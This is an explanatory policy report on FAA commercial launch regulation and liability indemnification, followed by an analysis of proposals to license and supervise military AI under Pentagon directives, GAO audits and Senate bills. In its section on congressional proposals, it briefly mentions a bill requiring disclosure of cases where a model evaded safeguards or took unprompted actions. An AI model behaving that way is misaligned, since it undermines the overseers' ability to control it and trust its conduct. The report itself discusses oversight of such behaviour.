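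In January 2025 Starship exploded on its seventh flight and dropped debris around the Turks and Caicos Islands, outside the airspace the FAA had closed beforehand. Via Satellite (2025) reported that controllers slowed or held other aircraft, and that several pilots asked to divert because they were running low on fuel. The only confirmed damage was minor damage to one vehicle (Patton, 2025, *FAA Starship Flight 7 Mishap Investigation Closed*).

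*We're Too Close to the Debris* (Vogell, Philip and Waldron, 2026) found that the FAA had predicted that Starship would cause "minor or minimal" disruption. The eighth Starship exploded in March. After one Starship explosion, a pilot who was short of fuel declared an emergency and flew 283 passengers through a debris zone to reach an airport. A limit on the chance of debris hitting a plane does not account for the danger of closing airspace at short notice.

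Neither the FAA nor the transportation secretary tried to suspend or revoke Starship's licence. The FAA did close a much larger area for the ninth flight and told SpaceX to avoid the busiest hours. All the debris from that flight fell inside the closed area.

In January 2026 the FAA warned pilots flying beneath rocket routes about "catastrophic failures resulting in debris fields", according to *FAA Examining 11 Rules to Streamline Commercial Space Activity* (Daleo, 2026). The agency had previously told ProPublica that a catastrophe was "extremely improbable" because it limited how many aircraft were exposed to the danger.

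Five months later, a memo of 8 June 2026 removed the FAA's main limit of this kind (Head, 2026, *FAA will accept more risk to aircraft from space debris*). The limit had allowed no more than 6,412 aircraft a year to cross the outer parts of the danger zones around launches and reentries. The FAA had chosen that number to be 95% confident that falling debris would cause no fatal accident in 80 years. The most dangerous inner zones remain closed to all aircraft.

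The FAA continued to investigate failures. After Starship's twelfth flight, on 22 May 2026, it required SpaceX to lead another investigation before the rocket could fly again (Spaceflight Now, *FAA requires SpaceX-led mishap investigation before resumption of Starship launches*, 2026). It closed the case seven weeks later (BNN Bloomberg, *U.S. agency closes Starship review ahead of SpaceX’s next test flight*, 2026). In September the fourteenth Starship became the first to reach orbit.

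Outsiders cannot easily check these investigations. Vogell and Philip (2026) obtained a heavily redacted report on one of the 2025 explosions for *Club Med, a Disney Cruise and an Exploding Starship*. The report shows that SpaceX used tourists' videos to help track the falling debris. The FAA refused to release information on where the debris fell, so independent experts cannot compare those locations with the predictions made before launch.

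### Part 450 and the push to loosen it

According to the FAA (2026), all launch and reentry licensing has come under Part 450 of the federal regulations since March 2026, replacing four older sets of rules. The rules for single-use rockets had prescribed methods in great detail, while those for reusable rockets were so general that companies could not tell what the FAA wanted. Part 450 mostly sets a result, such as the casualty limit, and lets each company propose how to achieve it.

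This flexibility makes the review harder, because FAA staff have to judge unfamiliar methods. In 2024 the head of the Commercial Spaceflight Federation, a trade group, told Congress that the consultations before an application had become "an endless back-and-forth process". FAA officials blamed "growing pains" and incomplete applications. By June 2025 the agency had granted eight licences under Part 450 and refused one. Two of the eight took longer than 180 days, but the 180 days don't include the consultations, which are the companies' main complaint.

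In August 2025 President Trump ordered the transportation secretary to "reevaluate, amend, or rescind" Part 450 as appropriate. Most of the resulting proposals came out in the second half of 2026, and none of those described here had taken effect by early December.

In July 2026 the FAA proposed to waive requirements under 13 laws for launch and reentry licences. The laws include the Endangered Species Act and the National Environmental Policy Act, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *DOT Issues Proposed Rule to Waive Environmental Regulations for Space Launches*. The FAA relies on an existing power to waive legal requirements that are not needed to protect public safety, property, national security or foreign policy.

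Five more proposals followed in October. They mainly concern paperwork, such as electronic applications and combining three safety analyses into one, according to the US Department of Transportation's *Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Announces Five Actions*.

Three proposals in November concern the safety calculations more directly. One would let a company switch off a rocket's abort system for one phase of flight and turn it back on later, if aborting in that phase would do little to reduce the danger. Another would let companies show that a vehicle falling out of orbit uncontrolled would break into pieces too small and scattered to hurt several people at once, instead of calculating the casualties from each failure.

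The last of the three proposed changes would combine the results of aborted flights and off-course flights into one average for each type of failure. Jspace News' *FAA proposes three changes to commercial launch safety rules* (2026) reports that the FAA wants to end confusion over how many calculations it requires, and that the change would save each operator $1,347. The saving is small, but a single average can hide a rare and very harmful outcome behind a common and mild one.

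On 7 December the US Department of Transportation announced two further proposals. Companies would no longer have to count their own staff when calculating the danger from debris. They would also be exempt from the FAA's ground safety rules at commercial sites on government land if they used federal safety services that the FAA had already approved. None of the autumn proposals, as the department describes them, would raise the limit of 0.0001 for the public. The department plans a larger overhaul in 2027, according to *Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Supercharges American Dominance in Commercial Space*.

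### One office with two jobs

Critics see a conflict of interest in the office's duties to promote private launches and protect the public, because an office charged with promoting launches may be slow to stop a dangerous one. Congress acted on a similar worry about aviation in 1996, after an airliner crash in Florida killed 110 people. It removed the promotion of air travel from the FAA's duties but left the office's duty to promote launches in place.

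Defenders reply that promoting the industry and regulating its safety support each other, because a rocket that killed bystanders would set the whole industry back. A 2006 study by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found no evidence that promotion had interfered with safety regulation, though it warned that conflicts could arise as space tourism grew. Sean Duffy, the transportation secretary, says that the recent changes speed up progress "without compromising on safety". Jan Hasselman, a lawyer at the environmental group Earthjustice, told Novelly that the changes belong to "a broader pattern of deregulation".

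Both sides can cite the FAA's conduct since then. The agency has repeatedly grounded the rockets of the country's dominant launch company and tried to fine the company for breaking its licence terms. But it also stopped limiting how many aircraft could fly through the outer danger zones just as the government was pressing for many more launches. Giving another office the job of promoting the industry might not have prevented that change, because the president and the transportation secretary set the launch targets, and the FAA answers to both.

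## Who pays when a private launch harms outsiders

A launch that meets every FAA safety limit can still fail over a town. The 1988 amendments divide the cost of the damage among the company's insurer, the government and the company itself.

### The position before 1988

The 1984 Act let the transportation secretary decide how much liability insurance a company needed. It set no upper limit and offered no help if claims exceeded the required amount. Most companies also needed a government launch site, so they had to agree terms with the Air Force or NASA, which expected them to bear the risk of damage to government property and to outsiders. A rocket that fell back on its pad at Cape Canaveral could do very expensive damage without harming the public.

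Liability insurance of all kinds had become scarce and expensive in the United States in the mid-1980s, and space insurers had just paid out for a series of lost satellites.

The *Commercial Space Launch Act Amendments of 1988* open with five findings by Congress. Congress found that the launch industry must be internationally competitive and that federal policy should recognise the country's treaty responsibility for its citizens' activities in space. None of the findings mentions the people a rocket might hit. Congress wrote the scheme mainly to help the industry, though it also made injured outsiders more likely to find someone able to pay.

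### Insurance, government money and the remainder

The amount of insurance depends on the maximum probable loss (MPL), the largest loss the FAA thinks reasonably likely from a launch.

| Part of the loss | Who pays | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Up to the MPL | The company's insurer | At most $500 million |
| Above the MPL | The government, if Congress votes the money | $1.5 billion in 1988 dollars |
| Everything beyond that | The company, or whoever else is legally liable | None |

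The company must also insure government property against damage, up to a separate maximum probable loss of at most $100 million. The U.S. Code section on liability insurance lowers both required amounts if the world market does not offer that much cover at a reasonable cost. After a very expensive accident, insurers might raise their prices or withdraw from the market, which could increase the government's share of the cost of later accidents.

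The ceiling on government payments rises with inflation. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) put it at about $2.7 billion in 2012 and $3.1 billion in 2017. Consumer prices have since risen by about a third, so it is roughly $4 billion in late 2026. The ceilings on company insurance do not rise automatically. The transportation secretary can propose changes to them, but the Code still gives the 1988 figures, so inflation has gradually shifted more of the potential loss to the government.

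One insurance policy protects everyone who takes part in the launch, including the satellite's owner, the suppliers and the government. If debris hits a farm, the farmer might sue the launch company, the maker of a faulty valve or both, and the same policy would cover the claims. The government's promise also covers claims against the company's customers and contractors.

The government will not pay any part of a claim that results from wilful misconduct by the licensed company, but the law makes no similar exception for carelessness, even serious carelessness. Under the FAA rule in the eCFR's *United States payment of excess third-party liability claims*, the government may pay from the first dollar if the policy has an exclusion that is usual for that type of insurance, or if the required period of insurance has ended.

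The government pays only "successful" claims, so an injured person must first win in court or reach a settlement. Since 2015, the U.S. Code has allowed only federal courts to hear these cases. The payment provisions do not specify whether the person has to prove carelessness. In 2000 Congress asked the FAA to study whether all space transportation should count as "ultrahazardous", which could make companies liable without fault. An industry advisory committee told the agency that this classification was neither necessary nor appropriate, according to the FAA's *Liability Risk-Sharing Regime For U.S. Commercial Space Transportation* (2002). Foreign governments claiming under the Liability Convention do not face this uncertainty about fault.

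### Congress has to vote the money

People in the industry call the government's promise "indemnification", but it is weaker than an ordinary indemnity. Ground Based Space Matters' *U.S. Space Launch and Reentry "Indemnification"* (2018) describes it as a mechanism for Congress to vote on whether to provide the money. GAO likewise concludes that the government is not legally liable until Congress appropriates the money.

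If claims seem likely to exceed the insurance, the transportation secretary must survey the damage and report to Congress. Once a court determination indicates that liability may exceed the insured amount, the president has 90 days to submit a compensation plan. The plan includes the total claims, a proposed source of funds and, if needed, a draft law. The government can pay only if it had notice of the claims and a chance to help defend against them. It must also approve any settlement it is to pay for, but it cannot dispute the size of a final court judgment.

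The Senate has to consider the plan within 60 days of continuous session. If a committee holds it for more than 20 days, supporters can move to take it from the committee. Debate on the plan lasts at most ten hours, and senators cannot amend the resolution. These rules make it hard to block a plan by delaying it, but they apply only to the Senate and do not require anyone to vote for the plan.

The statute caps government payments in general at $1.5 billion plus inflation, but it caps a compensation plan for a single accident at $1.5 billion without mentioning inflation. PolicyRisk's *Paying Claims Exceeding Liability Insurance and Financial Responsibility Requirements* reproduces the section as it stood in April 2026. Ground Based Space Matters applies the inflation adjustment to both caps. If a court or Congress took the words literally, any payment above $1.5 billion would need separate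 legislation.

### One accident at two sizes

Suppose a rocket veers inland and crashes into an industrial district. The FAA has set the MPL at $100 million, and nobody has committed wilful misconduct. The table shows who would pay if successful claims totalled $900 million or $6 billion, assuming the government's ceiling is $4 billion.

| Successful claims | Insurer | Government, if Congress agrees | Company |
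|---|---|---|---|
| $900 million | $100 million | $800 million | Nothing |
| $6 billion | $100 million | $4 billion | $1.9 billion |

If Congress refused to pay, the company would owe $800 million after the smaller accident and $5.9 billion after the larger one. If Congress approved only $1.5 billion, that would cover the full $800 million after the smaller accident but leave the company owing $4.4 billion after the larger one.

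SpaceX might be able to pay sums like these, but a small launch company would probably go bankrupt. Americans who had won in court would then receive only part of what the company owed them. If the rocket had fallen on Mexico, the Mexican government could claim the full amount from the United States, because the Liability Convention does not cap compensation.

### Cross-waivers

A launch involves many firms with expensive property close together. To stop them from suing one another after an accident, each licence requires cross-waivers, agreements under which the participants bear their own losses. If a rocket explodes with a customer's $300 million satellite on board, the customer cannot recover the loss from the launch company, even if the company's mistake caused the explosion, but it can insure the satellite. Each firm also takes responsibility for injuries to its own employees.

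The government signs a waiver too, but only for property damage above the amount the company has to insure. If the required property insurance is $100 million and an explosion does $130 million of damage to a federal launch pad, the insurer pays $100 million and the government absorbs the other $30 million.

Outsiders sign no waiver and keep their right to sue. Government employees working on a launch can also claim under the company's liability policy. A provision that Congress added in 2015 requires passengers to waive their claims.

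The waivers make the insurance cheaper to provide because insurers do not have to allow for lawsuits between contractors over whose part failed. According to the FAA's 2002 study, the waivers also drew more insurers into the market. In 2012 the FAA excused SpaceX's customers from signing waivers for flights to the International Space Station because their existing agreements served the same purpose, according to the Congressional Research Service.

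### How the FAA calculates the insurance

Expected casualties are an average over every possible outcome of a launch, while the maximum probable loss (MPL) is an estimate of how bad a rare accident could be. In calculating the MPL, the FAA excludes third-party losses with less than a one-in-ten-million chance of happening and government property losses with less than a one-in-100,000 chance.

The agency considers the rocket, the launch site, the payload and the flight path, and estimates how many people different failures could hurt. Suppose simulations of a launch gave these results:

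| Casualties | Chance of at least this many |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 1 million |
| 25 | 1 in 10 million |
| 100 | 1 in 100 million |

The FAA would base the maximum probable loss (MPL) on 25 casualties. It values each casualty at $3 million, which gives $75 million, and adds a percentage for property damage. An accident with 100 casualties is possible, but the company does not have to insure against all of it.

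Until 2016 the FAA used a single accident scenario instead of a range of simulated ones, and it always added 50% of the estimated casualty losses for property. Under that method, the estimated loss from an accident with 22 casualties would have been $99 million, with $66 million for the people and $33 million for property. That was also the average maximum probable loss (MPL) for the licences in force in January 2012. Individual figures ranged from about $23 million to $267 million, according to GAO's *Commercial Space Launches* (2012).

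### Why the promise looks almost free

If the FAA's threshold is accurate, the government should hardly ever have to pay. Multiplying the original ceiling by the chance of a loss above the MPL gives the expected cost of the promise:

$1,500,000,000 × 1/10,000,000 = $150 per launch

The estimate is too high in one respect, because it assumes that every accident above the MPL would use up the whole $1.5 billion. With today's ceiling of about $4 billion, the figure is $400 per launch or reentry. Even at fiscal 2025's record of 204 launches and reentries, the total would be about $80,000 a year.

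Launch companies could not buy the same protection for close to that price. In 2012 brokers told GAO that liability cover cost about 1% of the insured amount or less, so a $100 million policy cost up to about $1 million. Insurers were generally willing to cover about $500 million per launch, though one thought $1 billion might be possible. They collected only about $25 million a year in premiums for space liability worldwide, so a single disaster could cost them many years of premiums. Insurers must keep money available for such a loss and want to be paid for doing so.

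Insurers also have less reason to trust a one-in-ten-million estimate than the FAA's formula suggests, because there have been too few launches to check it. FAA officials told GAO that their probabilities were rough. If the true chance of a loss above the MPL were one in 100,000, the expected cost to the government would be up to $40,000 per launch, or about $8 million a year at the 2025 launch rate. That is a hundred times the cost implied by the original estimate, though still modest for the federal budget.

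The promise therefore seems cheap for the government and valuable to the companies. The $150 figure does not include any effect on how carefully companies behave.

### What GAO found wrong with the calculation

GAO's main complaint in 2012 was that the FAA had valued a casualty at $3 million since 1988. Two insurers and two firms that model disasters thought this was probably too low. The FAA cited a 2002 study of aviation casualties to support the figure, but the study was already ten years old. Adjusted only for inflation, the 1988 figure would be about $8 million today. At that value, the old method would require $264 million of insurance for the accident with 22 casualties, instead of $99 million.

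The flat 50% for property was another weakness. The modelling firms said they normally estimate the damage to buildings first and work out the casualties from that, since a collapsing building hurts more people than a damaged roof. In a 2007 review, the FAA and outside consultants had already advised against the flat percentage, because some accidents damage a lot of property but hurt few people.

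GAO also criticised the use of a single scenario. Insurers estimate hurricane losses by simulating tens of thousands of storms over a detailed database of properties. FAA officials doubted that this method would be more accurate for rockets, and the experts GAO consulted disagreed about whether it could work. One thought nobody had built such models because the government's promise left insurers little need for them.

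The officials defended their method as cautious, saying it always produced higher insurance requirements than the alternatives they had compared it with. GAO could not check this because the officials had not documented the comparisons. Later work gave them some support. GAO's *Commercial Space Launch Insurance* (2017) reports that FAA contractors found the agency had probably been overestimating casualties by relying on an unrealistic scenario. In April 2016 the FAA began simulating a range of accidents and also reduced the percentage for property. Both changes tended to lower insurance requirements.

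The FAA kept its value of $3 million per casualty. That value was low, but the agency's earlier, cruder method had helped to make up for it by overestimating the number of casualties. The new method is more realistic and removed much of that offset, so the government may now be carrying more risk than before.

GAO's *Commercial Space Launch Insurance* (2018) added that the FAA had not reconsidered its probability thresholds after changing the method. These thresholds determine how the risk is divided between companies and the government. GAO still lists its recommendation to reconsider them as open. On a smaller point, the FAA had concluded by May 2026 that one simulation tool was best for all launches.

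A committee drawn largely from the industry has asked the FAA to change the rules in the companies' favour. Its report, *Part 440 Financial Responsibility* (2024), recommends raising the threshold for third-party losses to one in a million and keeping the value of a casualty at $3 million. In the simulated example above, the new threshold would cut the number of casualties counted from 25 to 10, and the insurance for them from $75 million to $30 million. The government's share would then begin $45 million lower, and the expected cost of its promise would rise tenfold by the arithmetic behind the $150 estimate.

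The committee argues that policies of $300 million to $400 million would be unreasonable and probably unobtainable across the whole industry. This is hard to reconcile with the $500 million per launch that insurers described in 2012, though there are now many more launches to insure. The committee's complaint about secrecy is stronger. The FAA refused to give it full access to reports on the contractor's software used to calculate the figures, so companies cannot tell which features of a launch make their insurance expensive.

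### When NASA buys the launch

NASA sometimes buys a launch that does not need an FAA licence. Before 2017, it required the contractor to buy as much insurance as was available at a reasonable cost, up to $500 million, and sent any larger claims to Congress. A 2017 law, codified in the U.S. Code as *Indemnification; NASA launch services and reentry services*, lets NASA agree in the contract to indemnify the contractor.

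NASA's terms closely follow the FAA scheme. The contractor insures itself up to a maximum probable loss, which NASA calculates, and the limits on the insurance and on the government's share are the same as the FAA's. NASA and the contractor must sign a cross-waiver. Congress still has to provide the money for the government's share.

Unlike the FAA scheme, NASA's indemnity is offered at the agency's discretion, and only for activities that the contract defines as unusually hazardous or nuclear. NASA may exclude wilful misconduct, whereas the FAA scheme always does. NASA also calculates the risk for the launches it buys. For licensed launches, the FAA calculates the risk, and the company does not have to negotiate for the government's promise.

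NASA cannot use this power for a flight that needs an FAA licence or permit, such as SpaceX's cargo flights to the space station. The 2017 law leaves in place an older power to indemnify contractors under Public Law 85-804, which the Defense Department also uses.

### Other countries' promises

American launch companies have long complained that their competitors get a better deal. GAO compared the main launching countries in 2012:

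| Country | Where government cover began | Ceiling on government cover |
|---|---|---|
| China | $100 million | None |
| France | €60 million (about $75 million) | None |
| Russia | $80 million or $300 million, depending on the rocket | None |
| United States | The MPL, on average $99 million | About $2.7 billion |

The foreign figures came from studies published in 2002 and 2006, so they may not describe today's rules. For some launches, the American promise took effect at a lower loss than the foreign ones. But companies told the FAA in 2001 that rivals used the promise's expiry date against them when competing for customers, and that needing a vote in Congress was a further disadvantage.

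Competition is a weaker argument for the promise than it used to be. From 2002 to 2011, American companies made about 17% of the world's commercial launches, compared with 43% for Russia and 24% for France. In 2024 they made nearly 60% of all launches worldwide, according to the Congressional Research Service. Reusable rockets and lower prices explain much of the change. In 2012, GAO could not establish whether ending the promise would drive customers abroad, though companies expected to pass on any extra insurance costs.

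By contrast, Britain's Space Industry Act 2018 lets people injured on the ground claim from the operator without proving fault, and requires the operator to reimburse the government for claims brought against the state. Regulators could cap this reimbursement in a licence but did not have to. The Space Industry (Indemnities) Act 2025 requires every spaceflight licence to set a cap, and the state covers anything above it. Because the cap is in the licence, a company knows the limit before it launches and does not have to wait for a vote after an accident.

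### A promise that nobody has used

Congress first made the promise for five years and has since extended it ten times, for periods ranging from one year to almost nine. In 2013 and again in 2014, Congress acted only after the promise had expired. The latest extension, part of the annual defence act signed in December 2024, runs to 30 September 2028, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *Biden Signs the FY2025 NDAA*.

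The promise is therefore in force in December 2026. The deadline is for the FAA to receive a complete licence application, so a company that applies in time keeps the protection for launches under that licence after 2028. The promise does not cover flights under experimental permits, such as the SpaceShipTwo flight that crashed in 2014. It also does not cover what a satellite does once in orbit (Tolliver, Fowler and Merrifield, *U.S. Commercial Launches of Space Nuclear Systems*, 2025).

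No claim is known to have reached the government's share. By 2012, insurers had not paid any claims for a licensed American launch, and no commercial launch anywhere had led to claims large enough to require payment under a government's promise. Tolliver and colleagues report that companies had still not invoked the American government's promise to pay when Congress renewed it in 2015. The accidents since then, including Starship's, have done little known damage to outsiders.

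Insurers have paid some claims after government launches. An Air Force launch failure in 2006 caused about $30 million of property damage, according to a broker GAO interviewed. That is less than a third of the average maximum probable loss (MPL) in 2012.

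## The view that military AI developers should be licensed and supervised

A rocket company must satisfy the FAA before it launches, partly because the people under the flight path cannot check the rocket themselves. Some researchers and members of Congress want similar protection for people who might be near a military strike. They propose that a public authority review an AI system before soldiers use it, then keep supervising the system and its supplier.

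The strictest version would require a company to hold a licence before supplying any military AI. The proposals discussed here are less strict. They would put duties into purchase contracts or require a senior official to approve certain uses.

### The case for checking before use

An army soon learns that a rifle is faulty because its own soldiers suffer. But if targeting software mistakes a tractor for a tank, the harm falls on a farmer who had no part in the purchase, and the army may never learn of the mistake. The buyer's self-interest therefore does little to protect outsiders. The laws of war also may not require compensation for the farmer's family after an honest mistake, so a check before use could be the farmer's only protection.

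In *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence*, a report for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Goussac and Boulanin (2026) argue that governments should do this checking through their purchasing. They point out that a contract determines what the supplier must deliver and prove, and who answers for certain failures. In their view, states' legal duties and policy commitments already require buyers to ask whether they need a system, to remain able to test the supplier's claims independently, and to make clear who is responsible for each decision.

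Supporters of this view also want governments to publish their requirements for suppliers, including acceptable error rates and testing protocols. A company could then design for those requirements from the start instead of altering a finished product.

A purchasing condition can work much like a licence, because a company that fails to meet it loses the sale. But it binds only companies that want that particular contract, and the buyer can drop it when in a hurry. Toh and Mullins want the government to rebuild its own technical expertise, which would likewise make it a stronger buyer but would not require developers to hold a licence.

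Goussac and Boulanin drew on public documents, interviews with selected officials and a closed workshop. They found it hard to establish how states apply their commitments on responsible AI when buying AI systems. Their case therefore rests more on legal and practical reasoning than on evidence that better purchasing has prevented harm.

### Matching the steps of a launch licence

Soldiers usually operate military AI, so copying the launch licence directly would mean the government licensing its own army. The closest workable equivalent is to require official approval for each type of use and place duties on the supplier.

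| Launch licensing | Counterpart for military AI | Closest existing practice in the Pentagon |
|---|---|---|
| Policy and payload reviews | Approval of intended uses | Senior approval of some autonomous weapons; legal review of weapons |
| Safety review against a casualty limit | Independent testing against an error limit | Operational testing, without a common error limit |
| Approval of changes to a licence | New tests when the supplier changes the model | Retesting rules for autonomous weapons |
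| Accident investigation | Incident reports and a search for the cause | Investigations of particular strikes |

For military AI, the counterpart of a payload review would look at what the system is for. With the armed drone in the earlier example, an authority might approve attacks on armoured vehicles in open desert but not near farms. Approving the use makes more sense than approving the model, because the same language model can both summarise supply records and suggest targets.

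The drone's maker would have to show how often the drone mistakes civilian vehicles for military ones, and independent testers would repeat the trials. A military equivalent of the FAA's casualty limit would have to set a maximum error rate for stated conditions, and it would be useful only if tests could predict failures in battle.

The FAA proposed to fine SpaceX partly for using a new control room without approval. A software supplier can change the model that recognises targets, which is much more important than a control room, without altering anything a soldier can see. An update that improves recognition of tanks could also make the model misidentify tractors more often, so testers would need to repeat the relevant trials.

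A targeting mistake by a military AI system would be harder to investigate than a rocket launch accident, because the military holds the strike records while the company understands the software. Investigators would need access to both the records and the software, and somebody would need the power to suspend use of the system until the investigators found the cause.

### The Pentagon's approval process for autonomous weapons

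The Pentagon already has a two-stage review for some autonomous weapons under Directive 3000.09, an internal rule from 2012 that was last substantially revised in January 2023. A law passed later that year requires the Pentagon to tell Congress when it changes the directive. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Arms Control Association, July 2026) still described the 2023 review process as the existing one.

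Three senior officials must approve a covered weapon before its formal development begins: the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The weapon is reviewed again before the military fields it, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the one for research. The officials consider, among other things, whether the weapon has passed realistic tests and whether operators can understand and control it.

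The directive exempts several kinds of system from this review, including weapons that attack only targets an operator has selected and certain supervised systems that defend bases or ships against incoming attacks. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the senior review for an urgent military need, but the weapon must still pass a legal review.

The drone that hit the tractor would normally need both approvals because it selected its own target, but Maven would not, since a person orders each strike.

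The directive also requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". As the Arms Control Association notes, nobody has clearly defined that phrase. It does not necessarily require a person to approve each target.

### Legal reviews and operational tests

Separately, lawyers in the military services review new weapons. They mainly ask whether a specific rule bans the weapon, whether it would cause needless suffering, and whether it is inherently indiscriminate, meaning that nobody could aim it at a lawful target. These questions suit a new type of bullet or mine better than software. A drone that can distinguish tanks from tractors in its intended use could pass even if it sometimes confuses them. The services rarely publish the reviews, so outsiders cannot tell how strict the services are about error rates.

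Operational testing comes closer to the FAA's safety review. Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 so that someone other than the officials developing a weapon would judge whether it worked in realistic conditions. The director reports to the defence secretary and to Congress. The office mainly oversees large weapons programmes. It is mainly concerned with whether a weapon will work in combat, and harm to bystanders is only part of that question.

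In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's operational testing office to shrink from 94 staff to 46. The FAA's space office had more than three times that reduced number in 2024. The Pentagon's latest budget request would also cut the testing office's funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association. The military services have their own weapons testers, but the office's staff are the most independent of the buyers.

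The testing rules also had weaknesses. In December 2025 GAO described the role of the Pentagon's testers as reactive and recommended bringing them into weapons programmes earlier. According to Military.com's account, *Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities* (2025), the individual services' policies generally reflected good testing practice no better than the department-wide policies did.

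### The January 2026 strategy

In January 2026 Hegseth told the Pentagon, in a new AI strategy, to act as if it were at war. The strategy treats slow testing, certification and contracting as "blockers" and creates a board that can waive internal requirements, but not laws, to remove them. Supporters of binding review have a reason to want it in a statute, since the Pentagon can change or waive a rule that exists only in its own directives.

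The strategy also aims to give the military the newest commercial models within 30 days of their public release. An independent tester would have to work very quickly to meet that schedule, especially when testing a model that helps select targets.

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published in October 2026, also reports that under the strategy, "Responsible AI", the Pentagon's programme for making AI safe and trustworthy, is to use models without supplier policies that could limit lawful military uses. This therefore weakens one outside check on how the military uses AI, while the new board makes some internal checks easier to waive.

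### What GAO found in October 2026

The same report examines how well the department follows its Responsible AI guidance, which began with ethical principles in 2020. The department added six broad commitments, called tenets, in 2021 and a plan with 64 tasks in 2022. The central AI office provides guidance, while the military services and agencies do most of the work.

GAO surveyed ten of these bodies, including the Army, the Navy and Special Operations Command, between June and August 2025. Each answered questions about one AI project. The projects included target recognition and a system for seeing through camouflage (Eisner, 2026, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*).

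EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) gives the main results:

- Four of the ten said that none of their project's requirements matched the Responsible AI tenets.
- Six had identified operational risks, and four had not.
- Seven said they would continuously monitor the system's outputs after deployment, and three did not know.
- Nine had set up oversight bodies in their guidance or begun to do so.

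Ten projects are too few to represent the department, which had reported 378 uses of AI by February 2026 and probably had more. The answers also came from the organisations running the projects. GAO collected them before the January strategy, so they cannot show its effect. Even so, it is a bad sign that four organisations had not identified operational risks in a project they had chosen, or helped to choose, for an audit of responsible use.

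Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) reports that an Air Force respondent complained of too little transparency about the data, algorithms or other features of companies' proprietary models. A Marine Corps respondent said the Defense Department's Responsible AI tools were unavailable on classified systems, where much of the most dangerous work is done.

The central programme was also understaffed. A 2023 memo authorised ten Responsible AI positions, including an ethicist, but only three had been filled by February 2026, and officials thought further hiring unlikely during a reorganisation. The council that coordinates the programme did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and it still had no charter. Twenty-nine of the plan's 64 tasks were unfinished in April 2026. The Pentagon agreed with GAO's recommendations to give the council a charter and to address the staffing problem.

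An earlier audit, GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), found that the Pentagon was not systematically collecting lessons from its AI purchases. Officials said department policy did not require it. One office could therefore agree to a weak testing clause with a supplier, and another could later repeat the mistake.

These findings support the argument for independent expertise inside the government more strongly than the argument for licensing. A licensing office with seven of its ten posts empty would also struggle to review AI, and could miss flaws, as the FAA did with SpaceShipTwo.

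### Proposals in Congress

The Senate bill on incident reports mentioned earlier is the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act, which Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, put forward in October 2026. Besides meeting its 72-hour and seven-day reporting deadlines, companies with AI contracts of $100 million or more would, according to Vincent, have to describe their security measures, who has access to their models, and any past cases in which a model evaded safeguards or took unprompted actions. They would have to certify at least every 90 days that this information was still accurate and complete.

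The defence secretary would have 180 days to write the detailed rules. The bill would give the Pentagon continuing information about its main suppliers, an important part of supervision. But its stated purpose is to protect the department from security risks, and its sponsors' comments focus on national security. It would not require anyone to approve a system before use. A smaller company selling the armed drone under a $50 million contract would not have to report at all, even though the drone might be more dangerous to bystanders than an office chatbot.

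In June, Gillibrand had proposed a much broader bill, the U.S. Senate's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026), which comes closest to the launch model. It would require a senior official, ranked at least under secretary or vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs, to approve "high-consequence" uses in writing. These include autonomous weapons and software that recommends targets for lethal operations.

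Before approving a use, the official would have to ensure that the department had completed several steps, as appropriate:

- realistic tests and a legal review;
- a record of the system's intended uses, limits and known ways of failing;
- procedures for operators to override it or shut it down;
- logs for later investigations, and monitoring after deployment.

The Pentagon would normally have to notify Congress 15 days before first deploying a new category of high-consequence AI. A contract clause would require AI suppliers to report incidents, and the department would have 90 days to add it to existing contracts. The reporting duty would cover companies whose models the defence secretary designated as important to national security, whatever the size of the contract.

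The bill would also go further than any launch law by banning most autonomous weapons, with exceptions that include certain supervised defences against incoming attacks. The drone that searches an area for armoured vehicles would be illegal, even if it performed well in tests.

The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the fiscal 2027 defence bill, finished on 10 June, takes a milder approach. The Arms Control Association describes its main provisions. The draft would write Directive 3000.09's review process into law and set standards for testing. It would require systems that people can supervise and stop, and that record the data and logic behind target selection. A new repository would collect reports of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The operational test office, whose budget the Pentagon wants to cut, would check that systems work against adversaries who adapt.

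The House committee had approved its defence bill a few days earlier, according to Roll Call's *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee* (2026). In November the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* still cited the Senate version by its bill number, which suggests that Congress had not yet enacted a final text. Congress could change or remove the AI provisions before enacting one.

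Congress passed some oversight measures in the fiscal 2026 defence act. LawAI, a legal research institute, says the law's notable parts include a framework for assessing AI models and a provision on waivers for autonomous weapons.

### Delay

The most serious objection to licensing military AI is that a late weapon can lead to soldiers' deaths, whereas a late rocket costs a company money. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) describes an attempt to shorten the Pentagon's historically lengthy approvals for weapons that shoot down drones. A base under attack cannot wait for a process like the FAA's, where consultations before an application can last for years.

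Supporters reply that one approval could cover a family of similar systems, just as one FAA licence can cover many launches. They add that a law could set a deadline for decisions and allow exceptions in emergencies. Gillibrand's June bill, for example, would let the Pentagon notify Congress up to 48 hours after deployment in extraordinary circumstances, though it would still require approval and testing before deployment.

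Clear rules might save time. Goussac and Boulanin argue that published requirements would reduce the repeated requests for documents that slow purchases. GAO reports that problems found during testing have contributed to delays in weapons programmes, which is a reason to test earlier. An extra approval could still be slow, but skipping checks may not always get a working weapon to soldiers sooner.

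Model updates are harder to fit into this system. If a full review takes six months and a supplier releases a better model every two months, the military will always be using an old one. A practical system would probably have to require a standard set of tests after each update and reserve the full review for changes in what the model does. Directive 3000.09 already takes a similar approach to autonomous weapons by requiring new tests after changes to a system and encouraging the use of automated tools to check software.

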